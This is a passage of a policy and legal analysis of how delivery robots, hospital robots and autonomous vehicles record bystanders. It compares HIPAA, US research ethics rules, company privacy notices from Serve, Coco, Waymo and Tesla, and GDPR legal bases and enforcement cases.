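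Serve acknowledged in its annual report that Moxi's operations "may" involve protected health information and make the company a business associate. Axios' *Austin robotics firm set to ramp up production on nurse helpers* (2022) reported that Moxi was connected to electronic hospital records, and Thomaz told WHYY that she wanted events such as the discharge of "the patient in room 402" to trigger the robot's tasks. A system triggered this way handles patient information even with its cameras off. Its task log can also be combined with video. If the log shows a discharge from room 402 at 2:10, it may identify a person with a blurred face who is filmed leaving that room a minute later.

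Federal guidance on film crews offers the closest analogy. The Department of Health and Human Services tells hospitals that they must get written authorisation from every patient concerned before letting the media into treatment areas where patient information is accessible. Blurring the patients afterwards is not enough, because the crew has already had access to their information. HIPAA does not require hospitals to keep the media out of public waiting areas or entrances. In 2018, three Boston hospitals agreed to pay $100,000, $384,000 and $515,000 to settle with regulators over film crews, the American Hospital Association reported.

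The same guidance treats a film crew that works for the hospital differently from a television crew. The hospital can make the crew a business associate under a contract that limits what it does with patient information and requires it to return or destroy that information after the job. This arrangement suits Moxi, Diligent's delivery robot, when it uses its cameras to deliver a sample. It is less suitable when Diligent keeps the images to train a model for its whole fleet, because that work mainly serves the company and its other customers.

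Training may still be lawful if the contract allows it. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it*, which concerns organisations that exchange medical records, explains that a business associate may de-identify patient information only as far as its contract allows, because de-identifying is itself a use. Once the information is de-identified, HIPAA no longer restricts it, and the company may use it for any purpose that other laws permit. By this reasoning, a hospital could sign a contract allowing a company to de-identify footage of patients and use it to train pavement robots, and HIPAA would not require anyone to ask the patients.

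This makes the standard for de-identification important, and blurring faces and text may not meet it. One way to meet it is to remove a fixed list of identifiers. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the list includes full-face photographs and comparable images, voice prints and any other unique identifying characteristic, which might cover a distinctive tattoo or gait. With this method, the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. The other way is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

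The timing of blurring affects everyone who handles the files later. HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* confirms that a cloud provider holding only properly de-identified data is not a business associate. If Moxi removed the identifiers before uploading anything, the cloud provider would never receive patient information, whereas removing them in the cloud means identifiable footage has already left the hospital. A hospital negotiating with any robot supplier should therefore ask where de-identification takes place, what happens to the originals, and whether the contract permits training for other sites.

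### A church pilot without video

Blair and colleagues at the University of Glasgow faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale. They placed a social robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom, also a visitor attraction, for three days. The robot was a Furhat, a tabletop head with a face projected onto it from behind, and a separate microphone stood in front of it. It asked departing visitors survey questions and answered their questions about the building's history, and it could do both in six languages. The researchers had designed it with the church.

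The Glasgow team declined to record video "for ethical and consent reasons". They wanted to study how visitors naturally met the robot, and stopping people to complete a consent procedure first would have changed those encounters. Instead, one researcher roamed the church floor and wrote field notes. The robot still used its camera and microphone to hold conversations, but the team did not store video of visitors. The paper does include still photographs of visitors near the robot.

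A large A2 sign beside the robot explained the researchers' method and what data they were collecting, and stated that all sensor inputs were processed locally rather than by outside companies. Several visitors read the sign and then left without using the robot. They stood in front of the robot while they read, and others who might have tried it decided not to wait.

We can't tell from the field notes whether these readers were refusing. Some may have objected to the data collection, while others may have satisfied their curiosity. The researchers suspected that their wording was too complex and technical. Even so, readers could walk away before the robot engaged them and still see the rest of the church, an option that a patient in a hospital corridor rarely has.

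The setting influenced other reactions too. One visitor happily spoke to ChatGPT on a phone but did not want to be seen using AI in public. Another feared that the robot would disturb the quiet and did not want other people looking over. Deleting the footage would not have addressed either concern. Some visitors would talk to the robot only if they could film it on their phones, which hid their faces from its camera. The researchers recreated this scene in their laboratory to show readers what the robot saw.

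Because the researchers declined to record video, nobody can go back and check a gesture that the observer missed, and one roaming researcher's notes cannot train a model to recognise when somebody wants to talk. The paper notes that social robotics researchers have no real-world dataset of such encounters filmed from the robot's point of view, while companies that record by default can keep improving their models. The complaint is fair, because careful researchers do fall behind. It is a reason to find volunteers or stage more scenes, but a visitor's prayer is still private even if footage of it would be useful.

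### Datasets filmed on campuses and in a café

Universities have released recordings of people going about their day, and three of these datasets show how much depends on the place and on later use. The best known of those recorded by a robot is JRDB, named after Stanford University's robot JackRabbot. It contains 64 minutes of 360-degree video and LiDAR data in 54 sequences, recorded indoors and outdoors on the campus. Annotators drew more than two million boxes around people in the images so that other researchers could train and test software that detects and tracks pedestrians.

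The same people return to a campus every day, so it is less like a pavement than it seems. JRDB's file names give the location and date, such as a particular campus café on 7 February 2019. Anyone who knew a student's habits could use them to narrow a search for that student in the footage. Researchers also keep adding labels. A later extension, JRDB-Social, describes individuals' attributes and how groups interact, so the dataset now holds more information about people who walked past the robot years earlier.

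DukeMTMC came from eight fixed cameras at Duke University in North Carolina, which filmed more than 2,700 people over 85 minutes in 2014. The researchers labelled each person's path from one camera to the next to improve software that recognises the same person in different views. Such software is as useful for surveillance as it is for robots. Brainwash took its name from a San Francisco café with a public webcam. Stanford researchers saved a frame from the stream every 100 seconds and produced 11,917 images with about 91,000 labelled people, to train software that detects people in crowds.

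Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in June 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey had traced their users for a project called MegaPixels and the Financial Times had reported on the trade in such images. Chinese surveillance companies had used DukeMTMC, and the datasets' users also included researchers at a Chinese military university. Stanford removed Brainwash at the request of the researcher who had deposited it, and announced no finding of misconduct. Duke found that its team had violated the terms set by its ethics board, which had approved recording indoors and sharing the data only on request. The team had filmed outdoors and put the files on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised to the people in the footage.

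The two withdrawals therefore had different causes. At Duke, the researchers departed from the conditions of their authorisation to record. In the Brainwash case, the café could authorise a webcam in its own room, and customers who noticed it might have accepted that strangers could watch, but neither had agreed to a permanent, labelled dataset for training detectors. An owner's permission covers the use the owner knew about, and an assessor should write that use down.

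Withdrawal also came too late to stop all use of the data. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC and two other contested datasets, and found that researchers kept using withdrawn data through copies and derived versions.

### What research ethics rules exempt

Researchers who film in public often rely on an exemption in the Common Rule, the American regulation that protects people in federally funded studies. The exemption covers research that only observes public behaviour, including by visual or sound recording, if the study meets one of three conditions. The first is that the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects. The second is that disclosing the data would not put the subjects at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, education, job prospects or reputation. The third is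 that an ethics board allows identifiable recordings after a limited review of the privacy protections.

Clear video of faces usually fails the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on the place. Footage of students crossing a courtyard may pose little risk, but a man filmed entering an addiction clinic could lose his job as a result. The exemption is narrower for children. It covers observing them only when the researchers don't take part in the activity, and researchers can't use limited review to qualify.

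The rule's definition of private information includes behaviour in a context where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, so applying it requires assessing the site. A worshipper in a side chapel can more reasonably expect this than a commuter on a platform, even though anyone may enter either place.

Whether a study counts as observation also depends on what the robot does. A robot that only stands in a corner resembles a camera on a tripod, but if it approaches people to see how they react, the researchers are intervening in the behaviour they record. Canada's national policy on research ethics waives ethics review for observation in public places only if the researchers stage no intervention and do not interact with the people observed, those people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the published results identify nobody. A study that sent a robot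 towards pedestrians and then released the raw video would probably fail the first and last of these conditions.

Companies that develop robots with their own money are mostly outside the Common Rule. They may cite its exemption for observing public behaviour, but an exemption from ethics review does not give anyone permission to record. The exemption is also part of a review system in which a board can examine the plan and, as at Duke, hold the researchers to it.

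## What commercial fleets record by default, and whether that sets a precedent

Ethics boards rarely oversee commercial fleets, so the companies' privacy notices are the main public account of what the fleets record. Companies write these notices themselves, and outsiders can seldom check them against what the machines do. But companies word them carefully, so differences in wording between fleets or countries are informative.

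The table compares what the four companies tell people outside the machine. Serve Robotics last updated its notice on 19 October 2026, and Waymo its policy on 25 August 2026. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, which covers cars that customers own, dates from February 2026. Coco (2022) dated its policy 19 May 2022, so it may no longer match the company's practice.

| | Serve | Coco | Waymo | Tesla (customers' cars) |
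|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 October 2026 | 19 May 2022 | 25 August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Video | Robot cameras record the surroundings | Several cameras record; a remote pilot watches live | External cameras on every side | Clips of up to 30 seconds can leave the car |
| Sound | Yes; in Australia only when an event triggers it | Not mentioned for robots | Microphones for sirens, with safeguards to limit voices | Clips of up to a minute, if the owner opts in |
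| Training on street video | Yes, as a secondary purpose | Not mentioned | To "test and improve" vehicles, in the European terms | Yes, if the owner agrees |
| Retention | No fixed period | No period for robot video | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Recipients | Cloud storage providers and security vendors | Service providers and business partners | Service providers; authorities on legal request | Affiliates and service providers; no sale of personal data |
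| Rights of bystanders | US state rights exclude public spaces; access and correction in Australia | Written for users | Request forms in Europe and Canada; a special one for the UK | Requests by email or post, subject to local law |

None of the four commits to deleting street video after a set number of days. Serve decides how long to keep robot data by considering possible legal claims, regulations and its contracts with delivery partners. A pedestrian cannot look up any of these, and there is no obvious date when footage stops being useful for training.

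### Serve's American and Australian terms

Serve lists primary and secondary purposes for its robots' recordings. The primary purposes include safe navigation, protection against theft, evidence after accidents, mapping and the development of better navigation systems. The secondary purposes include AI training, sharing marketing and analytics data with authorised third parties, and "human movement modeling for various applications". Separating AI training from better navigation is odd, since Serve improves its navigation largely by training models. Perhaps the secondary entry refers to models with other uses.

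The notice is also vague about who receives the recordings. Its section for Californians lists cloud storage providers and security vendors as the recipients of robot video and audio. That section does not list AI developers, although Serve told investors that it licenses video and LiDAR to them. The closest the notice comes to disclosing this is a general statement that the robots collect data for "operational and commercial purposes".

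In its notice, Serve describes the rights of Californians to see, correct and delete their information, and says residents of Florida, Illinois, Georgia and Texas may have similar ones. It excludes "information collected in public spaces" from all of these state rights, but later mentions "enhanced verification for requests involving robot-collected data", which suggests that it does consider some such requests. A pedestrian who wants a clip deleted cannot tell from the notice which statement applies. The ordinary identity check would not help them, because Serve compares contact details with its records, and it has no contact details for someone who only walked past.

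The exclusion is Serve's own position, and a company cannot cancel a statutory right by leaving it out of a notice. The sentence near the end, "As long as you interact with us, you are agreeing to this Privacy Notice", is also Serve's own position. Someone who steps aside for a robot has arguably interacted with Serve, but they have not agreed to anything.

Serve's Australian addendum, effective September 2026, overrides the main notice wherever the two conflict. Serve says its cameras and other sensors monitor the surroundings continuously, while its microphones record only when certain events trigger them, for safety. Each robot carries visible notices with a QR code that links to the terms. People who think a robot has recorded them can ask for access to the recording or for their information to be corrected. Serve aims to reply within 30 days, and anyone dissatisfied can complain to the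 national privacy regulator. Serve promises to destroy or de-identify personal information it no longer needs.

Serve also lists training among its purposes in Australia, but words it more narrowly, as training and improving its "proprietary" navigation, mapping and safety systems. This does not rule out other uses, because the addendum also refers to the purposes in the main notice.

The robots do the same job in both countries, so if they can deliver food safely in Australia with microphones that switch on only for set events, they do not need continuous sound to steer. Serve may well operate its American microphones in the same way, since it lists "audio recordings for environmental monitoring" in the main notice without stating when they start and stop. But it commits to a limit only in Australia. The law is the most likely reason, because Serve cites the country's Privacy Act throughout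 the addendum and acknowledges that state laws on listening devices may apply.

What a fleet records by default can therefore depend on the law as well as on engineering need. Serve's cameras run continuously in Australia despite the stricter terms, which supports its claim that its robots need them to navigate. The comparison is less helpful on training. Serve trains on footage under both sets of terms, but perhaps only because it considers training lawful in both countries.

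### Coco's old policy and new partners

Coco's 2022 policy says its robots' video is used for tracking, security, and maintenance or troubleshooting. It says a remote pilot would watch the video live, and others might view it later for safety or quality checks. The policy does not list model training among these purposes. A more general clause allows research and creating new products, but it covers information about "you", and the policy is written for people who use Coco's service.

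A reader of that policy would probably not have expected the plan Zhou described in October 2025, to pretrain a navigation model on the fleet's video. Coco could argue that training is a form of research, or it may have updated its terms. Even so, the case shows how a company can start recording for one reason and later find a more valuable use for the large archive it has built up.

Companies other than Coco may also learn from its robots. In March 2025, Coco Robotics (2025) announced a research collaboration in which it would use OpenAI's models and the two companies would share "insights", in Coco's case from more than half a million deliveries. The announcement does not mention handing over footage. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI would gain access to data from the robots to train its own models. That is a plausible reading of "insights", but it comes from a brief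 summary in an article about Coco's funding. Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Backed Robot Delivery Startup Raises $80 Million* (2025) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invested in Coco and led an earlier funding round, which shows that the companies are close but not that OpenAI has the video.

The technical details are clearer for Coco's other partner, Niantic Spatial, a mapping company that grew out of the maker of the game Pokémon Go. In March 2026, it announced that Coco would use its Visual Positioning System (Niantic Spatial, 2026). Satellite positioning often fails between tall buildings, so a robot may stop at the wrong door. The system compares live images from the robot's cameras with Niantic Spatial's image database to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing, according to *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino,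 2026).

Niantic Spatial built the first version of its model from scans of landmarks that players chose to film and submit, although people in the background had no such choice. The company told Gioino that the model now increasingly learns from data that its business customers generate, but did not specify whether this includes images from Coco's robots. If it does, images recorded by default are replacing scans that at least the person filming had chosen to submit.

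### Who gets a choice at Waymo and Tesla

In the general part of its policy, Waymo says its external cameras detect important things around the vehicle and help operate the service. In the part for Europe, it adds that it uses recordings from vehicle cameras and microphones to make maps and to "test and improve our autonomous vehicles", and that its data may include the faces of people in public. It does not use the word "training" there, but "test and improve" is broad enough to cover it.

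The procedures for bystanders also vary by country. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* has a section for UK residents only on images from sensors outside the car. They can use a form to request access or erasure. If they ask for access, Waymo sends a blurred video of about 30 seconds from the place and time they specify. For the rest of Europe and for Canada, the main policy links to a general form for people without accounts. American pedestrians get a general email address and phone number.

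The British form is demanding because the person must know exactly when and where the car passed. But it shows that Waymo can search at least some of its stored street video by place and time for someone who has never been a customer. If Waymo can do this in London, technical difficulty is a poor reason not to offer it in Phoenix.

Customers tend to get more choice than bystanders. In April 2025, an unreleased page of Waymo's app leaked, and the company told Gizmodo that it was developing a way for riders to opt out of data collection for machine learning.

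Tesla's default for customers' cars is more restrained than the delivery fleets'. The car processes camera images on board and does not send Tesla a continuous recording. Tesla automatically receives clips of up to 30 seconds after a serious event such as a collision. It receives "fleet learning" clips, also of up to 30 seconds, only if the owner has agreed to share data. Tesla calls these clips anonymous because it doesn't link them to the owner or the car. This doesn't anonymize a pedestrian whose face is in the clip, and the owner cannot consent for them.

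The default changes when Tesla runs the service itself. Its undated *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* again describes fleet-learning clips of the street but no longer makes them depend on anyone's consent. For riders in the invitation-only early access programme, Tesla collects "exterior camera analytics" by default and describes this as temporary. Passers-by are in the same position with a robotaxi as with a private Tesla, because only the private car's owner ever had a choice.

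Tesla has addressed at least one privacy notice to bystanders. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) is for people who have seen one of its marked test cars, which send images and video to Tesla's servers to train driver-assistance systems, including pedestrian detection. Tesla tells them that they have rights over the data under local law, but that these may be limited because it does not collect the data in a way that identifies anyone. This is partly reasonable, because a company should not start recognising faces to answer requests. But Waymo's British form for such requests requires only a place and a time.

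### Whether common practice can change the law

The street recording described in these notices does not set a legal precedent for a company setting up a new fleet, because a precedent is an earlier decision by a court. Common practice can still influence the law indirectly, because some legal tests depend on what people reasonably expect, and that depends partly on what usually happens.

The argument from common practice is circular in the same way as the *Katz* test. If judges go by what people actually expect, companies can make their recording lawful by continuing it until everyone expects it, and pedestrians never get a chance to refuse.

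Serve's Australian terms contain a test of this kind. The company says it may use personal information for a new purpose without consent if that purpose is related to the original one and within the person's "reasonable expectations". As more robots train on street video, it becomes easier to argue that pedestrians expect it. The QR codes help people find out about the recording and complain, but they also strengthen this argument, because the company can say that nobody should have been surprised.

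Courts do not have to accept this reasoning. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, companies routinely logged people's locations, and the justices still protected the records. Those decisions bind only the police, but they show that judges can recognise that a practice is widespread and still refuse to let that decide what is reasonable.

Custom binds regulators and legislators even less, since they often make rules because a harmful practice has become common. Public pressure can change a default too. Axios' *Watch out for self-driving cars* (2019) recalled that Google's Street View was controversial until the company started blurring faces and number plates. Axios also asked driverless-car companies about bystanders' privacy, and the few that replied gave no specifics. Waymo now has a form for people its cars may have filmed in Britain, and Serve has a complaints procedure for people its robots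 record in Australia. Both companies present these as rights under local privacy law.

Common practice is more useful as evidence of how little recording companies can manage with than as a precedent. If Tesla can train on 30-second clips, and Serve can run robots whose microphones stay off until something happens, a regulator can ask their competitors why they need to record more, even when those competitors appeal to industry practice.

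### Competition and the safety argument

The commercial argument is that a company that records less than its rivals will train worse models and lose customers. Street recording is widespread. The carmaker Rivian tells the public that it may collect pedestrians' personal data while filming to improve its driver-assistance features. Uber goes further by separating recording from transport. It says in an undated notice, *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, that third-party operators drive ordinary vehicles fitted with outward-facing cameras, and that it shares the video with partners that develop self-driving systems.

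Companies face pressure to keep up with their competitors, and a single company can do little about it. But this pressure is a reason for a common rule rather than for unlimited recording, because a limit on every competitor would leave none of them at a disadvantage. The rule would have to apply across borders. Otherwise, a company could record freely in a country with weak protection, train its model there and use it everywhere, while a rival recording only under strict rules would have less data to train on.

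Rivals also probably don't need equal amounts of footage. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, told Gioino that the company trains its models on high-quality scans of "very concentrated places" so that the models can interpret poorer data from elsewhere. This method is for mapping, and training a model to predict how pedestrians behave may require more variety. Still, it suggests that a company can make up for some missing footage by choosing better footage.

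Safety is a much better reason to record than competition. Uber does not blur faces in its training data. It says human drivers use small cues, such as eye contact or a quick turn of the head, to judge whether someone is about to cross, and a model trained only on blurred faces cannot learn to use them. If this is right, blurring every face could make self-driving cars slightly worse at avoiding the people whose privacy it protects. The argument also doesn't depend on existing practice, so it would have justified recording by the first camera car too.

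Uber gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell how many accidents the unblurred faces would prevent, or whether a smaller collection from consenting volunteers would work nearly as well. The argument also covers only faces that give a driver useful information, such as the face of a woman at the kerb who glances at an approaching car, and hardly applies to a man reading on a bench behind her. Even where it applies, it doesn't settle how long to keep the faces. Uber says it stores the data only as long as necessary to train and improve self-driving models, which could be a very long time. It does prohibit its partners by contract from identifying or profiling anyone in the recordings, and people can ask Uber for access or deletion, depending on where they live.

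### Whether people have accepted the cameras

The social version of the argument is that people get used to the cameras, stop noticing them and so accept them. Some evidence supports the first part. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) reports interviews about privacy with users of automated vehicles. Only three had specific concerns about their vehicles, while thirteen were indifferent. One of the thirteen said, "Maybe I should be but I'm not", which sounds more like not having thought about the matter than having approved of it.

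The participants used the cars and benefited from them. The only one with a detailed concern was a privacy researcher, who was worried about others. She said a parked Tesla can record people who come close to it, and she didn't think they understood this. People who do not know they are being recorded cannot have accepted it, however familiar the car has become.

People outside the vehicles seem less relaxed, at least when they have a reason to speak up. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes comments on driverless cars in San Francisco, where residents had lived with them for some time. One person missed being able to walk through the city "without being constantly scanned and analyzed by autonomous camera turrets". Others objected that companies were using the images "for who knows what" or sharing them with the police, and the study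 also notes a concern for people seeking abortions. People who write such comments usually feel most strongly, so the comments show what the objections are but not how many residents share them. They also show that seeing the cars every day had not made everyone accept the cameras.

Field studies of robots have found similar concerns. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras on robotic rubbish bins. Others were enthusiastic and suggested that the robots could help blind or homeless people. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) summarises earlier surveys and interviews about delivery robots, which also found a mix of enthusiasm for the robots' efficiency and concern about privacy, safety and jobs. People can welcome a robot and dislike being recorded by it, so a delivery service's popularity is weak evidence that they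 accept its cameras.

The same caution applies to larger surveys. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analysed answers from more than 1,200 people in Pittsburgh about sharing the road with driverless cars. It covers safety, infrastructure and trust among pedestrians and cyclists. Trusting a car to stop at a crossing does not mean agreeing to let its owner keep a video of you crossing.

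Researchers, too, sometimes rely on custom. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a team placed a robot on two university walkways and studied how bystanders reacted when the robot was uncertain what to do. The team did not ask passers-by caught on video for consent, citing similar practice in other field research. They also blurred identifiable features, so the custom they followed included some protection, which is more than Uber offers in its training data.

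That study also illustrates how little anyone can conclude from people who keep walking. The robot was out for about twelve hours, and at the foot traffic the researchers measured, some 12,000 people would have passed it. Of those, 24 engaged with it. The researchers interviewed those 24 and another 21 who had left without engaging. The thousands of others may have been in a hurry, uninterested, content to be on video or unaware of the camera, and a company that films a similar crowd has no better way of knowing which.

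## Finding a legal basis under European data protection law

A company may be allowed to film thousands of people in the European Union without knowing whether they agree to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lists six legal bases for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. The company must choose a basis for each purpose before it starts recording. These rules also apply to companies based elsewhere if they monitor people's behaviour in the EU.

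### When footage counts as personal data

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about a person whom somebody can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A clear picture of a face is enough, even without a name, since a neighbour or colleague could recognise it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines on video devices that the GDPR does not apply to a car's parking camera if it picks up neither number plates nor anything else that could identify passers-by.

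LiDAR data may or may not be personal data. A single sweep that records a vague upright shape probably identifies nobody, but a series of sweeps showing the same tall figure with a stick leaving the same house at 7:40 every morning probably identifies someone. The company should therefore assess complete files rather than single frames. CMS also counts data that engineers may not think of as personal, such as touch-sensor readings taken when a robot comes into contact with somebody.

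Blurred video raises a harder question, because the company that blurred it may still have the originals while the company that receives it does not. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, which it describes in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU authority responsible for failing banks collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that the authority had not told them about this.

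The judges held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the authority could identify the writers when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses identical definitions.

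If a robot company blurs the faces in its street video, keeps the originals and licenses the blurred copies to an AI developer, the copies remain personal data for the robot company because it can match them to the originals. They may not be personal data for the developer, but this is harder to establish for video than for written comments, because a pedestrian with a blurred face may still be identifiable from their gait, coat, dog or front door. Whether or not the developer can identify anyone, the robot company must tell people, when it films them, that it passes footage to AI developers.

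If the company destroys the originals and nobody can reasonably identify anyone in the blurred footage, the GDPR stops applying to that footage. It does apply to the filming and the blurring, so the company needs a legal basis for both.

### The household exemption

The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household reasons. The leading case on cameras is *Ryneš*, which the EU Court decided in 2014 under an earlier law with the same exemption. After several attacks on his family's home, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. After another attack, the recording led the police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court ruled that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household matter. It added that a homeowner's interest in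 protecting his family and property could still count in favour of the recording, so a camera that falls outside the exemption is not necessarily unlawful.

A company that runs delivery robots cannot use the GDPR's household exemption. The owner of a domestic robot often can while the robot stays indoors, but CMS stresses that the exemption covers only the owner. A manufacturer that processes the footage in its own cloud must comply with the GDPR even if all its customers are exempt.

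The Dutch data protection authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, a feature meant to protect parked cars from thieves and vandals. When an owner switched it on, four cameras by default filmed everything around the car continuously and kept an hour of footage, according to the regulator's statement in PONT Data&Privacy's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023). Katja Mur, a board member of the authority, gave the example of an owner who parks in front of someone's window and later watches what the person inside was doing. *Dutch watchdog decides against fine after Tesla alters security cameras* (Sterling, 2023) quotes her statement that if every car filmed like this, "no one could go anywhere in public without being watched".

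Tesla changed the feature during the investigation. The cameras are now off by default and start when somebody touches the car. Previously, suspicious movement nearby could trigger them. The headlights flash to warn passers-by, and the car keeps at most ten minutes of footage, as DataEthics.eu's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy friendly* reports. The authority closed the case without a fine. It also concluded that the car's owner, not Tesla, is legally responsible for the filming, because the clips stay in the car and Tesla does not receive them.

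The case offers other companies limited guidance because the inquiry concerned security clips that never reached Tesla, so it did not decide whether the company may train its models on clips that do. It also did not end the dispute over what Tesla tells buyers. According to IAPP's *Tesla to warn of security camera risks in Germany* (2023), German consumer organisations sued Tesla, alleging that it had misled customers by not warning them that Sentry Mode could break data protection rules, and Tesla agreed to give such a warning.

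### Who is responsible once the manufacturer trains on the footage

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. If a supermarket hires delivery robots and the manufacturer stores their video so that the supermarket can investigate accidents, the supermarket is normally the controller and the manufacturer its processor.

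Once the manufacturer copies clips to train a model for its whole fleet, it is a controller for that use and, as CMS notes, needs its own legal basis. Calling the manufacturer a processor in the contract does not change this, because controller status depends on who actually makes the decisions. If the two companies plan the training together, for instance because the supermarket gets cheaper deliveries in return for the footage, they may be joint controllers, which must agree which of them answers requests from the public.

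Sharing the footage also needs a legal basis. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected machines a right to the data their machines generate, but CMS notes that this right does not justify handing over images of third parties. When remote support staff outside the EU can look through a robot's cameras, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply.

### Why most legal bases do not fit

Getting consent from passers-by on a pavement is unrealistic, but the GDPR also allows a company to process personal data when a contract requires it. A delivery company's contract with a customer justifies processing the data it needs to deliver that customer's lunch, but not filming the people its robot passes on the way.

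CMS considers that, in most cases, the duty to prevent accidents under safety law does not oblige a company to film. Safety rules require manufacturers to manage risks but let them choose between a barrier and a camera, so they do not require anyone to monitor the surroundings continuously. Where a law does require particular logs, the company can rely on that law for those logs. Otherwise, the company should raise its duty to prevent accidents when it weighs its own interests against those of bystanders, where the duty is a strong argument.

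The GDPR also allows processing that protects someone's vital interests. CMS gives the example of a care robot that finds a fallen, unresponsive person and sends their picture and location to the emergency services. This basis would justify the emergency call, but not the hours of filming before it.

People who work where the robot operates are a special case. A robot in a warehouse or hospital inevitably records the routes and pace of the staff, and in Germany the works council generally has a say in introducing it. CMS considers sensors that protect workers easy to justify, but expects employers to have more difficulty justifying reusing the same data for analysis or training.

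### Legitimate interests for a pavement robot

That leaves legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate aim and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. CMS calls this the only viable basis for recording uninvolved people in public. Public authorities cannot rely on this basis for their official tasks, so a state university with a research robot usually must use the law that gives it those tasks.

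In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training AI models, provided that the company passes a three-stage assessment and adopts robust safeguards. For example, a company whose pavement robots keep blocking people with pushchairs at dropped kerbs might want to train its navigation model on video of these encounters.

In the first stage, the company names its interest, which must be lawful, specific and real. "Improving our AI" is too vague to assess, while getting robots to move out of the way of pushchairs is specific enough. A commercial interest can qualify, but the possibility of selling the footage one day probably does not, because the Board excludes speculative interests.

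The second stage is necessity, where the company has to consider whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data. It could stage the scene with volunteers, simulate it, or save only the seconds in which a robot and a pushchair meet. If it still wants all of its street video, it should be able to show that the smaller collections produce a worse model, which will be difficult if it has never measured how its model improves with more footage.

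The GDPR requires controllers to take account of the state of the art when they design for privacy, so the standard rises as hardware improves. According to CMS, some sensor chips can already detect a person and pass on only the result, such as "Person two metres away, evasive manoeuvre initiated", rather than the image. Once such chips are available, controllers will find it harder to argue that a robot needs to send raw images to a server to steer.

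In the third stage, the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the video. For storage, the usual starting point is a May 2018 judgment on dashcams by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. After a collision, a driver had offered his dashcam video as evidence. The judges found that he had broken data protection law by filming his whole journey without any particular reason, when a camera could have saved only a short clip in response to a collision. They still allowed the civil courts to use the video. A company therefore cannot defend continuous recording by pointing to a trial in which the footage proved useful.

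The court applied the German law in force before the GDPR, but CMS still treats the judgment as a blueprint for robots. The judgment supports using a ring buffer for crash evidence. It does not address how much ordinary traffic a developer may record for training, because the Magdeburg case did not involve training.

In 2019, Austrian police near Salzburg stopped a Volkswagen test car because of unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was testing and training a driver-assistance system designed to prevent accidents, and it recorded the traffic around it, partly to analyse errors. According to LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022), a press release from Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner, magnetic signs with a camera symbol and the required information were missing by mistake. Volkswagen also had no data processing contract with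 the firm that carried out the drives, had not assessed the risks in advance, and had not described its protective measures in its records.

The commissioner, Barbara Thiel, fined the company 1.1 million euros for these four breaches, each of which she considered minor. Volkswagen accepted the fine and had already corrected the faults. Thiel found nothing wrong with the research drives themselves. She had no concerns about collecting the data or processing them further, in particular because the system was meant to make roads safer.

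Her view is the best support developers have for training on street video in Europe, but it is a regulator's assessment of one research project, and no court has tested it. The operator of a delivery robot can make the same safety argument, but it is weaker. A car at 50 kilometres an hour can kill a pedestrian, so the benefit of better software is large, whereas a slow delivery robot is more likely to get in someone's way. The robot also films people from closer up and for longer.

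### What tips the balance

The balance also depends on what people can reasonably expect, but a company cannot change that just by putting a sign on its robot. Under the Board's video guidelines, a shop owner cannot claim that customers expect cameras because a sign at the door announces them. Under Opinion 28/2024, informing people is likewise not enough on its own to create that expectation. The sign is still required, and leaving it off counts against the company.

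The table lists facts that a company can establish before it starts recording. No single fact is decisive, and strong measures in one row can make up for a weak point in another.

| | Helps the company | Helps the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correcting a known fault that affects pedestrians | Building a store of video for future products |
| What it keeps | Short clips around a set event | Every shift from start to finish |
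| Identifying details | Removed on the robot before storage | Removed later, with the originals kept |
| Place | A shopping street | A clinic entrance or a school gate |
| Recipients | The company's own engineers | Other companies under a licence |
| Objections | The company can find and exclude a clip by time and place | Nobody can object without proving who they are |

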